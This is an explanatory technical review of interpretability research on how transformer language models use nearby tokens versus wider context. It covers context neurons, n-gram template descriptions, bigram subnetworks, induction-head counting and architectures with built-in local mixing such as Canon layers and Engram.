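Some early neurons respond to a particular token only in a particular kind of text. In their SoLU models, Elhage and colleagues found three early neurons for "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. None of them fired on "die" in English or in the other two languages. Other neurons responded to "<" in Python code, chat logs or web markup. In a smaller model, one neuron seemed to respond to many tokens that also occur in English but were German in context. In larger models, this neuron appeared to split into separate neurons for individual tokens such as "die".

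These observations rely on the neurons' strongest activations, so they may miss weaker responses in other languages. They also don't show whether the information about the language comes from the previous token or from a wider summary. Gibson's mechanism shows that even a first-layer neuron could use a wider summary, by combining the current token's embedding with the heads' summary and firing only if both match.

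The clearest examples of neurons that respond to the language itself come from the middle layers of Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to predict a passage's language, programming language or source from each neuron's average activation over the passage. An average can't distinguish a neuron that fires on all French words from one that fires only on French nouns, so they also recorded activations at every token. The neurons they found were active on most tokens in one context, such as French text or US patents, and mostly inactive elsewhere.

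Removing such a neuron mainly hurt predictions in the context it responds to. For French, the effect was much smaller in the 6.9-billion-parameter model (0.2%) than in the 70-million-parameter one (8%). The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons and may spread the same information over many of them, so the smaller effect doesn't mean that it makes less use of the language of a text.

Even these neurons respond partly to the local text. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, so some tokens can activate it alone. Many of the neurons for programming languages stop firing inside comments, although the surrounding file is still code.

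### German trigrams that rely on a German neuron

How a model recognises a short phrase can also depend on context. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied this in the smallest Pythia model in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They started from neuron 669 in layer 3 (counting from zero), whose activation at a single token distinguishes German from English with an F1 score of up to 0.97.

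They then looked for German trigrams that rely on this neuron. To remove its information about the language, they fixed its activation at its average on English text. They selected trigrams that met three conditions:

- the intact model predicted the trigram well
- fixing the neuron made the prediction much worse
- more of the damage came through later layers than from the neuron's direct effect on the output

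The last condition matters because the neuron also directly raises the scores of common German tokens. To isolate this direct effect, the researchers held the neuron's activation fixed but gave all later components their activations from a normal run. Any remaining damage had to come from the neuron's own contribution to the output. They used the opposite procedure to isolate the effect through later layers.

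To check that the model was responding to the trigram and not to the sentence around it, they also placed each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens. The final set contained 189 trigrams.

In the fully trained model, holding the German neuron at a fixed value more than doubled the loss on these trigrams, but raised the loss on German text in general by a little over 10%. Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose trigrams that were sensitive to the neuron. They acknowledge this and make no claim about n-grams in general.

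The model learned both the trigrams and the German neuron early in training, but at first, holding the neuron's activation fixed hardly changed its trigram predictions. Those predictions gradually came to depend on the neuron, while improving only slightly. A model can therefore make nearly the same n-gram predictions whether or not it relies on a context neuron, so its accuracy on n-grams doesn't show which mechanism it uses.

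Quirke and colleagues speculate that requiring a German context reduces errors from superposition, because it stops unrelated text from partly activating the neurons for a German n-gram.

The experiment shows that the predictions depend on the German neuron, but not that they depend on text before the trigram. The trigram's first two tokens may look German enough to activate the neuron by themselves, in which case the prediction would still depend only on nearby tokens. The experiment can't rule this out because the random tokens before each trigram were also German. A better test would place the same trigrams after English tokens. If the German neuron then turned off and the loss rose, that would show that the predictions depend on earlier text.

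The German neuron shows that a component that responds to a trigram may rely on another neuron's estimate of the language, which can depend on earlier text. This isn't evidence about early layers, though, because the German neuron is in the fourth of the model's six layers and the components that use it come later.

### Local detectors, switched detectors and context summaries

These examples suggest that sorting components into three types is more useful than sorting them into local and not local. A local detector responds to particular nearby tokens in any context. A switched detector responds to such tokens only if the earlier text has some property. A context summary responds to a property of the earlier text, whatever the current token is.

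All three can come from the same simple neuron. Let T be the contribution of the tokens in the window and C the contribution of earlier text, and suppose the neuron computes max(0, T + C − 3). In this invented example, T is zero for tokens other than "die" and C is zero in English text:

| Neuron | T for "die" | C in German | "die" in German | "die" in English | Other token in German | Other token in English |
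|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local detector | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Switched detector | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Context summary | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last four columns show the neuron's activation. A different experiment separates each pair:

- **Local detector and switched detector:** keep "die" and replace the earlier German text with English. The local detector stays on, and the switched detector turns off.
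- **Switched detector and context summary:** keep the German text and replace "die" with another German word. The switched detector turns off, and the context summary stays on.
- **Local detector and context summary:** either experiment works. Replacing the earlier text turns off only the context summary, and replacing "die" turns off only the local detector.

The replacement text has to differ from the original in the property the component responds to. Replacing one German document with another, for example, would make the switched detector look local. For neuron 1168, that property is whether the earlier text contains the current token, so the best test is to insert or remove a copy of that token about 200 tokens back and leave everything else unchanged.

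The result also depends on the window size. If the test keeps the last 100 tokens and swaps the text before them, a neuron that summarises the last 50 tokens would count as local.

Some neurons fit none of the three descriptions. The French neuron responds both to ordinary words in French text and to French names elsewhere, so either a French token or a French context is enough to activate it. Testing all four combinations would reveal this, because such a neuron fires in three of them.

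## Predictions that follow n-gram statistics

A model's predictions can follow n-gram statistics that it learned in training and stored in its weights, or n-gram counts from the text it is reading. Suppose a novel has mentioned a town called Salt Harbour five times, and the current token is "Salt". In the training data, "Lake" often follows "Salt", as in Salt Lake City, so a stored bigram table favours "Lake", while counts from the novel favour "Harbour".

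Only the stored table is a local function, because the count depends on everything the novel has said so far.

### Describing predictions with templates

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely statistics from the training data describe a model's predictions. Plain n-gram tables are a poor tool for this, because most long runs of tokens in a new text never occurred in training. Nguyen's rules therefore treat each recent token in one of three ways:

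- **Keep:** the training text must have the same token in this place.
- **Drop:** the rule removes the token, as if its neighbours stood side by side.
- **Generalise:** any token may stand in this place.

After "the old dog", for example, a rule that keeps all three tokens looks up what followed "the old dog" in training. Generalising "old" gives a rule that looks up what followed "the", any one token, and "dog". Dropping "old" gives the statistics for "the dog". Each rule turns its counts into probabilities:

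P(t) = (occurrences of the template followed by t) / (occurrences of the template followed by any token).

There are 13 distinct rules for up to three tokens of context and 233 for up to six. The largest set uses seven tokens.

Nguyen trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. For each prediction on held-out text, Nguyen computed the distribution from every rule and kept the rule closest to the model's own distribution. The main measure of closeness was the variational distance,

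d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens.

With seven tokens of context, the closest rule's top token matched the model's in 78.0% of cases on TinyStories and 65.0% on Wikipedia. The headline figures of 79% and 68% come from a different measure of closeness, the largest difference in probability for any single token.

### How choosing the rule afterwards raises agreement

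The procedure uses the model's output to choose the rule and then checks whether the rule agrees with that output. An invented example with two rules and one context, "the old dog", shows the effect:

| Next token | Rule A: keep all three tokens | Rule B: generalise "old" | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slept" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| "barked" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| "ran" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

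Model 1 is 0.25 from rule A and 0.15 from rule B, so the procedure picks rule B, whose top token is "barked", and records agreement. Model 2 is 0.10 from rule A and 0.30 from rule B, so the procedure picks rule A, whose top token is "slept", and also records agreement. The two models make different predictions after the same three tokens, but both count as following an n-gram rule.

Nguyen also tested a method called backoff, which doesn't use the model's output. It always uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data. Its top token matched the model's in 56.7% of cases on TinyStories and 43.9% on Wikipedia.

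Part of the gap between 79% and 57% arises because dropping and generalising tokens gives better rules than backoff has. A third set of results helps isolate the effect of choosing rules by their closeness to the model's output, because it allows only rules that keep an unbroken run of the most recent tokens, which are the same tables that backoff uses. When Nguyen chose among these tables in this way, agreement was 65.2% on TinyStories and 52.7% on Wikipedia. Using the model's output to choose therefore raised agreement by about 9 percentage points on both datasets, with only a handful of tables to choose from. The increase is probably larger with hundreds.

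Nguyen recognises the extreme case of this problem, in which a set with one rule for each token in the vocabulary, each giving that token a probability of 1, would always agree with the model. In reply, Nguyen points out that the distance to the closest rule also falls, from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven. But this distance cannot rise, because each larger set contains all the rules of the smaller ones. The final value is more informative. It means that, on average, about 27% of the probability would have to move to turn the closest rule's distribution into the model's, compared with 47% for backoff.

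Each rule is a local function of at most seven tokens, but the choice between rules could depend on the whole text. If the story said a page earlier that the dog was tired, the model might move from "barked" to "slept", and the procedure would switch from rule B to rule A. Even 100% agreement would therefore be compatible with a model that uses distant text at every step. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation, because the method gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit.

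Early in training, the model's predictions move closer to n-gram rules of every length. Later, they move away from rules that use up to four tokens of context but continue to move closer to those that use six or seven.

Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories long enough that it began to overfit, then tested it on inputs cut to their last few tokens. For inputs of two to seven tokens, the loss eventually rose even on the training stories, while the loss on the complete stories kept falling. Nguyen infers that memorising long passages was making the model worse at capturing short-range statistics.

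### Subnetworks that produce a bigram table

These comparisons use only the model's inputs and outputs. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched inside Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to a billion parameters for weights that could produce bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token.

They froze each model and attached to every weight a mask value between 0 and 1, by which the model multiplies that weight. They then trained the mask values to minimise

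cross-entropy(bigram table, masked model) + λ × (average mask value).

The first term rewards predictions that match the bigram table, and the second rewards switching weights off. Training gradually pushes each mask value to 0 or 1, so every weight ends up either in the subnetwork or out of it. Chang and Bergen left the embeddings, unembeddings and normalisation parameters unmasked.

The surprisals (losses at individual tokens) of the best subnetwork in each model had a correlation above 0.95 with those of the bigram table, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. The correlation stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, regardless of model size. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, were enough for a correlation of 0.959.

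The first MLP contains more of the subnetwork's weights than any other block. In the billion-parameter model, 82% of the subnetwork is in MLPs and 18% is in attention layers. Only about a third of those attention weights are in the query and key matrices, which makes sense because predicting a bigram doesn't require attending to other tokens.

Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model raised the loss sharply, about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork that Chang and Bergen had trained to imitate the full model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 Large continued one prompt with only line breaks.

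### What the subnetworks are evidence of

A search over hundreds of millions of mask values could build a bigram table out of weights that do something else in the model. Chang and Bergen tested this by randomizing all the weights of the billion-parameter Pythia model except the trained embeddings and unembeddings. Without a penalty on size, the search still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. Finding such a subnetwork is therefore weak evidence that training produced a bigram circuit. The trained embeddings provide much of the information, but with an empty subnetwork they reach a correlation of only 0.628.

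The subnetworks' location is open to the same doubt, because in untrained models they are also concentrated in the first MLP. Chang and Bergen suggest that this could follow from the transformer architecture and the training loss, perhaps because gradients are larger in early layers.

The ablation is stronger evidence, because removing a random set of weights didn't have the same effect. It shows that the full model depends on these weights, but not what they do. If they help convert the current token's embedding into a form that later layers can use, removing them would damage every later computation, including those that depend on distant text. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction at some early layer and then revises it.

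For the same reason, the subnetwork provides little evidence about locality. Its predictions resemble a function of one token when all other weights are set to zero, which switches off most attention weights. In the full model, attention may already have added information from other positions to the residual stream that the same MLP weights receive. This can happen from the first layer on in GPT-2, but Pythia's first MLP is local by construction, regardless of which table the search targets.

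The subnetworks also show that bigram information can remain easy to extract from a model long after its own predictions have moved away from bigram statistics. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the subnetworks were most compact at about step 4,000 of training, over 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigram statistics. Chang and Bergen estimate that half a million weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 at that point and 0.919 at the end of training.

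### N-gram tables from the weights alone

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extract n-gram tables from a model's weights without training a mask or running the model on any text. Their method follows separate paths through the model, each of which goes through some of the attention layers and MLPs and skips the others. If all L of these blocks were linear, the model's output would be an exact sum over all 2^L paths.

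A path that skips all attention layers depends on only one token, so feeding every token in the vocabulary through it produces a complete bigram table. A path through a single attention head connects two positions, so it produces a table of trigrams in which other tokens can come between the first token and the second.

Real blocks aren't linear, so the output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of the separate outputs. Chen and colleagues handle this with jets, a generalisation of Taylor series. In the simplest case, they write the output γ of a block as

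γ(x₁ + x₂) = w₁γ(x₁) + w₂γ(x₂) + remainder,

where x₁ and x₂ come from different paths and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The equation always holds, because the remainder is defined as whatever the other terms leave out.

The remainder can contain what researchers studying n-grams are looking for. For example, a neuron can recognise "Michael Jordan" by computing max(0, m + j − 1), where m and j are each 1 if the corresponding name is present and 0 otherwise. Either name alone gives 0, so both path terms are 0. The two names together give 1, all of which is in the remainder. A table built from the separate paths would not show that this neuron detects the pair.

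Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding more terms of the series does not generally make the remainder vanish. They present the method as a way to rewrite a model's computation rather than approximate it. Some of their expansions produce outputs very similar to the model's, but those expansions use activations from real sentences, so the similarity doesn't validate the n-gram tables, which also ignore position embeddings.

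The tables contain recognisable patterns. In the open model OLMo-7B, the path through one MLP promotes the suffix "-ing", and heads in the first attention layer seem to handle mathematical notation, dates and phrases such as "for … purposes". Chen and colleagues checked these roles by ablating the components and measuring the scores of the relevant tokens. All the scores fell, but by very different amounts. In Llama 2 7B, ablating an MLP lowered the score for "-ing" by 9.69. In OLMo-7B, ablating the head linked to "into account" lowered the relevant score by 0.0001, which changes a probability by at most about a hundredth of a percent of its value.

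Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may do the same job as the ablated heads, and that their tables include only some of the relevant paths. Both explanations are plausible, but an effect this small is weak evidence for the proposed role. The large drop also needs to be compared with the changes in other tokens' scores, because if ablating the MLP lowered every score by 9.69, the model's predictions would not change.

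A comparison of Llama 2 7B with its chat version shows that a model's behaviour can change much more than the bigram table extracted from it. Fine-tuning reduced the model's score on a standard test of toxic output from 21.25 to 0, but the probability of toxic bigrams in the extracted tables fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning hid the model's toxic knowledge without removing it. The most provocative prompts still produced toxic text in 84% of cases, compared with 88% before fine-tuning. However, the tables leave out the paths through attention, so they would also stay nearly the same if fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model uses context.

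These bigram tables depend on one token because the researchers selected paths that skip attention. They describe what an MLP would contribute if it received only that token's information, but they don't measure how much the MLP's actual output depends on the rest of the text.

### Frequent tokens as early guesses

The first layer seems to move the residual stream away from the current token and towards the next one. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's stream to the input embeddings and to the final stream, and measured how much rotation each map required. In GPT-2 Large, the first layer raised the median rotation to the input embeddings from 0 to 56 degrees and lowered the rotation to the final stream from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees.

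The logit lens is the simplest way to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to that layer's residual stream. The tuned lens first passes the stream through a linear map, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to show that early layers mostly predict very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer but only 33% of the final predictions. Almost 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 XL showed a similar pattern. They conclude that early layers have little information about the context, so their predictions follow corpus statistics,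 and later layers refine them.

The result depends on the choice of lens. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the predictions decoded from early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's well-known failure to decode those layers. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the tuned lens as the only evidence for the result.

The tuned lens may be too powerful, because a lens of this kind can produce predictions that the model itself never makes. Chang and Bergen found that a linear map applied to the raw embeddings, before the first layer, could produce predictions that correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.92 to 0.94 in two of three models.

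Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the lens favours common tokens because they dominate its training. They retrained it with the contribution of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common guess in early layers. On average, the lens gives frequent tokens about the same probability in early layers as the model does in its final output.

This second check suggests another reading of the 75%, because counting top guesses can make an uncertain prediction look like a strong preference for common words. For example, suppose a predictor ignores the text and always gives "the" a probability of 5%, equal to its frequency, and every other token a lower probability. Its average probability for "the" is exactly right, but "the" is its top guess at every position.

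These guesses are also weak evidence of how far back the early layers read. A guess based only on token frequencies needs no context, and a bigram guess needs only the previous token. But a layer that has already picked up the document's topic could still have "the" as its top guess if the topic doesn't yet favour a particular word.

### Counting n-grams in the text

If each input has its own statistics, researchers can study a model's use of n-gram counts from the input separately from its use of n-gram tables stored in its weights. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings from artificial languages. Each language comes from a randomly generated automaton, a simple machine that moves between states and emits a symbol at each step. An input contains several strings from one language, and the test languages do not appear in training,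 so a table stored in the weights cannot contain their statistics.

The transformers' predictions were close to those of smoothed n-gram models, which estimate probabilities from the strings in the input and reserve some probability for continuations that do not occur there. Akyürek and colleagues report that the transformers developed "n-gram heads", which are induction heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one.

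*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* gives an exact formula for what such a circuit can compute. In its construction, k heads in the first layer copy the last k tokens to each position, and a head in the second layer compares these tokens with the current ones. Let c_j(m) be the number of earlier positions where j of the k tokens matched and the next token was m, and let c_j be the total over all m. If every match counts equally, the predicted probability of m is

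P(m) = (e^κ/|V| + Σ_j e^(βj) c_j(m)) / (e^κ + Σ_j e^(βj) c_j),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and β is the strength of each match. The terms with κ are present only if the input begins with a start-of-text token.

Suppose k is 2, β is 2 and there is no start token. The current two tokens have appeared as a pair once before, followed by X. At four other positions, only one of the two tokens matched, and Y came next each time. At ten positions neither matched, and various other tokens followed. The weights are then e⁴ = 54.6 for X, 4 × e² = 29.6 for Y and 10 for the rest, which gives X a probability of 58% and Y 31%. If β is 5, X gets 97%. A large β reproduces a strict trigram count, while a smaller β also takes partial matches into account, which helps when the exact pair has occurred only once or twice.

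The head also gives the start-of-text token a fixed weight e^κ, which the model spreads evenly over the vocabulary. This has the same effect as adding a fraction of an occurrence, called a pseudo-count, to every token's count. A token that has not yet followed the current pair therefore still gets a nonzero probability.

The formula describes a transformer without MLPs, but the study also covers standard transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends on the previous k tokens. Models without a start token relied on partial matches. Models with a start token used pseudo-counts, and they matched the best possible predictor when the statistics after one context gave no information about those after another. When contexts with the same recent tokens had related statistics, the models combined both methods. The results show that transformers can learn to smooth counts in this way,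 but because these sequences are much simpler than natural language, they don't show how often large models do so on ordinary text.

In the example, the predictions depend on 15 earlier positions, which could be anywhere in the text. The circuit matches only two tokens at each position, but changing the token that followed any match changes the counts. A component can therefore agree almost perfectly with a trigram model and still depend on the whole context, if the trigram counts come from that context.

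### Why agreement does not establish a mechanism

An n-gram table can match the output of a component that uses distant text, because nearby tokens are often enough to predict the next token. Suppose they are enough at 70% of positions, and a model that uses the whole text agrees with the table at all of these. At the other 30%, distant text matters, and the model agrees with the table by coincidence in three cases out of ten. The overall agreement is 70% + 9% = 79%, even though the model uses distant text wherever it helps.

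Most of the agreement between a model and an n-gram table comes from positions where nearby tokens are decisive, but agreement there doesn't show whether the model's mechanism is local or uses wide context. Only positions where distant text points to a different answer can show that, and they may be rare in an ordinary sample. A better table doesn't solve this. For example, the smallest Pythia model's predictions of German trigrams hardly improved while they came to depend on a context neuron.

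The same reasoning applies to a single component. The next tokens that a neuron promotes may look like a row of a bigram table, but this list doesn't show what makes the neuron fire.

A context swap can settle the question if the new text gives each possible mechanism a different answer. For a component that seems to promote "Lake" after "Salt", the current token would stay the same, and three kinds of distant text with equal numbers of tokens would take turns before it:

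| Distant text | Stored bigram table | Count from the text | Component that uses the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel writing without the word "Salt" | "Lake" | No preference | "Lake" |
| The same, with "Salt Harbour" inserted five times | "Lake" | "Harbour" | "Lake" |
| A recipe without an earlier "Salt" | "Lake" | No preference | "and" |

Each entry is the next token that the component would promote most. Inserting "Salt Harbour" identifies a component that counts, and the recipe identifies one that uses the topic. A component that promotes "Lake" equally strongly in all three cases behaves like a stored table for this token. Repeating the test over many tokens and topics would show whether it does so generally.

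For the bigram subnetworks, this test is most useful in the first MLP of GPT-2, where the architecture doesn't determine the result. The test should measure how much the contribution of the subnetwork's weights changes inside the full model.

The test needs a slight change for Nguyen's rules. Researchers would find the rule closest to a prediction, replace everything before the last seven tokens, and measure the distance between the same rule and the new prediction. If the distance stays small, the last seven tokens were enough to determine both the rule and the prediction. If another rule now fits better, the choice between rules depended on earlier text, which none of the rules use.

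## Models with local computation built in

Researchers can also study local computation by building an operation on nearby tokens into a model's architecture and training the model again. If the modified model learns something that an ordinary model of the same size can't, the ordinary model probably had no way to perform that operation. If both learn the same thing but the modified model learns it sooner, the ordinary model may have spent part of its training learning the operation. But a change to the architecture affects everything a model learns, so a better score is only indirect evidence about the ordinary model's parts.

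### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues built local computation into models to test their account of induction heads, in which a previous-token head in a lower layer supplies information that the induction head uses in its keys. The account implies that an ordinary one-layer model can't form induction heads, because it has no lower layer to supply that information.

The "smeared key" architecture provides this information directly. Each head mixes every key with the key before it:

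k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. If s is 0, each position has its predecessor's key but keeps its own value. When "urs" recurs in "Dursley", a query that matches "urs" then retrieves the earlier "ley", and a single layer is enough for induction.

The researchers measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In ordinary models with two or more layers, this drop grows abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, when induction heads form. In ordinary one-layer models, it stays small. One-layer models with smeared keys also learned to use context this way, and two-layer models with smeared keys did so earlier in training than ordinary two-layer models.

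The smeared-key models otherwise had the same proportions and training as the ordinary ones, so the one-layer result is good evidence that the lack of previous-token information in the keys had prevented induction. The earlier change in two-layer models suggests that some of the training time before induction appears is normally spent learning a previous-token head.

Neither result shows how every ordinary model performs induction. Olsson and colleagues mention evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which a head attends to an earlier copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This produces the same behaviour without previous-token information in the keys. The researchers present smeared-key models with only one or two layers and warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models.

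### Short attention spans

Two older studies did the reverse and restricted how far some layers could attend. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, let each head learn its own span z. The head multiplies the attention weight of a character x places back by

m(x) = min(max((32 + z − x)/32, 0), 1)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The training loss includes a small penalty on z, so a head has a reason to keep its span short unless distant text helps.

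In a 12-layer model that predicted text one character at a time, every head in the lowest five layers kept the minimum span of 32 characters, or about six English words. A few heads in higher layers had spans of several thousand characters. In a similar model with a limit of 8,192 characters, the average span was 314 characters.

The method favours short spans, however. Every z starts at 0, where a small change in z affects only characters less than 32 places back. A head therefore gets no direct signal that a character 1,000 places back would be useful until its span has gradually grown almost that long. The spans of some higher heads did grow gradually, but a lower head that could benefit only from distant text might never have reached it. Together, the five short-span layers can still pass information across about 150 characters.

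Rae and Razavi (2020), in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, set each layer's attention range by hand. They used Transformer-XL, which processes text in segments and stores each layer's activations from earlier segments as a memory. In some layers they cut this memory from 2,304 positions to 128, which doesn't change the number of parameters.

In predicting Wikipedia text character by character, a 24-layer model with long memory in every layer scored 0.985 bits per character, a measure of prediction error, and one with long memory in only four evenly spaced layers scored 0.992. The placement of the long-memory layers mattered more than their number. During training, a model with long memory in its 12 lowest layers did worse than one with long memory in the final layer alone.

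The pattern was similar in an 18-layer model that predicted words:

| Layers with long memory | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All 18 | 18.3 |
| Three, evenly spaced | 18.4 |
| Last three | 18.6 |
| First three | 20.1 |

Restricting the lower layers therefore barely reduced performance, as long as some higher layers could still read distant text. Rae and Razavi suggest that a model should first build representations from local context, such as by joining characters into a name, before it searches thousands of positions back for an earlier mention.

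Long memory may also have worked better in higher layers because their stored representations are more useful to retrieve. A layer's memory stores the activations that the layer received for earlier text, so long memory gives the first layer access to nearly raw characters and the last layer access to representations that many layers have already processed. If this explains the ranking, the results don't show what the lower layers of an unrestricted model compute. Even a restricted layer could read the current segment of up to 384 characters plus the 128 before it, which is far more than an n-gram.

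A model can also use distant text in layers where it doesn't have to. The first layer of the smallest GPT-2 has heads that average over dozens of tokens, but a model trained without such heads might learn to gather the same information in later layers.

### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, added a cheap way to mix neighbouring tokens throughout the network. A Canon layer replaces a vector h_t with

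h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h_(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h_(t−3),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and the w's are learned. The full version does this at four points in each block: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the MLP, and inside the MLP. On the keys, it resembles smearing with a longer reach and a separate weight for each coordinate.

The first Canon layer's output depends on exactly four tokens. Later Canon layers are also local operations, but they operate on vectors to which attention has already added information from the whole text, so their output usually doesn't depend only on nearby tokens.

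The main experiments used small models and artificial tasks. One task lists pairs of names in which the second is the successor of the first, then asks for the k-th successor of a name without intermediate steps. The baseline was a Llama-style model with rotary position embeddings, trained on the same data for the same number of steps. In one version of the task, the baseline's accuracy was close to zero at k = 4, while the model with Canon layers exceeded 50% at k = 8. The Canon layers added about 0.5% to the parameter count.

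Canon layers probably do more than relieve the early layers of joining neighbouring tokens. When Allen-Zhu added them only to the first block, they recovered only a small fraction of the gain. The four Canon layers in that block can together reach 12 tokens back, which is enough to cover a name even in the version where each name has five to seven tokens. In some cases, the full set of Canon layers didn't speed up learning at k = 1, although it helped greatly at larger k.

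Allen-Zhu concludes that the benefit of Canon layers comes mainly from how the model learns. To answer a question about the fourth successor, earlier positions and lower layers must prepare information that was useless for the third. Canon layers give the training signal a direct path back to those positions, whereas attention must first learn which positions to attend to. With unlimited training, the ordinary model could eventually do about as well.

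The first-block experiment is good evidence against the simple account that Canon layers help by relieving early layers. The evidence for the proposed alternative is weaker, because a model might also need fresh information about neighbouring tokens in every layer. Results from models without position embeddings suggest this need. Those models failed almost completely on these tasks but matched rotary models once both had Canon layers, and they gained the least from Canon layers in the first block alone.

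The benefit also appears in larger models. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text. The 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers scored 62.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 60.6 for the baseline. It reached the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer tokens. However, it also applied rotary embeddings to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Canon layers.

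### When two designs reach the same score

The larger study also draws a conclusion about mechanism by comparing the performance of improved versions of two "linear" models, which compress the past into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to each token. Gated linear attention adds each new item to the memory. Gated DeltaNet first looks up what the memory already returns for that item and writes only a correction.

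Gated DeltaNet led by up to 1.1 points on the average of 13 benchmarks. With extra Canon layers, both models scored within 0.3 points of each other and had nearly identical training losses. Allen-Zhu suggests that Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate memory had largely been doing "horizontal mixing in disguise", meaning that it passed information between neighbouring tokens.

That would explain the result, but the same result could occur if the two mechanisms work differently and help with the same predictions. Suppose the next word can be predicted from either the phrase just before it or a sentence 200 tokens earlier. A model with better long-range memory could use the earlier sentence, and a model with Canon layers could use the phrase. Adding Canon layers to the first model would then bring little improvement, even though its memory had never mixed neighbouring tokens.

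A more direct test would change either the nearby or the distant tokens in Gated DeltaNet's input and measure which change affects the corrections it writes to memory.

### Engram and n-gram lookup

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek took a different approach and gave a transformer a table of n-grams. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, call this module Engram. At each position it works as follows:

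1. Merge tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation, then take the last two and the last three tokens.
2. Use eight hash functions for each of these n-grams to choose rows from large tables of learned vectors. Different n-grams can share a row, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
3. Join the rows into one vector e_t.
4. Compare e_t with the residual stream h_t to compute a gate between 0 and 1, and add the gated vector to the stream.

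Leaving out normalisation, the gated vector is

σ(h_t · W_K e_t / √d) W_V e_t,

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, W_K and W_V are learned matrices and d is the width of the stream. A short convolution then also mixes in gated vectors from 3, 6 and 9 positions back.

The retrieved vector e_t is exactly 3-local, but the gate isn't local, because h_t may contain information from any earlier token. An Engram module is therefore a switched detector. Nearby tokens determine what it retrieves, and the wider context affects how much of the retrieved vector reaches the stream. Removing the gate's dependence on context was one of the three changes that raised the loss most, so even a module designed for local patterns works better when its gate can use wider context.

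The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs and uses only a few for each token. The baseline and the Engram model both had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The Engram model had 55 selectable MLPs per layer instead of the baseline's 72, to make room for 5.7 billion parameters of Engram tables.

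| Measure | Baseline | Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Several retrievals from a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The last row uses an earlier Engram checkpoint with the same pretraining loss as the baseline, so a lower loss can't explain the gain. But accuracy on the simplest long-text retrieval task fell from 100% to 97.6%.

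Cheng and colleagues argue that early layers ordinarily use their computation to reconstruct names and fixed phrases, and that Engram makes this computation available for other processing. As evidence, they used the logit lens to show that early-layer predictions were closer to the model's final output in the Engram model than in the baseline. They also compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. At the last tokens of named entities, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the baseline.

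Both results fit the argument, but they don't establish it. A lookup table can write information about likely next tokens directly into the stream, which would improve early predictions even if the surrounding layers worked as before. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers. Two layers can represent names similarly, as measured by CKA, even if one retrieved the information from a table and the other computed it from the whole text.

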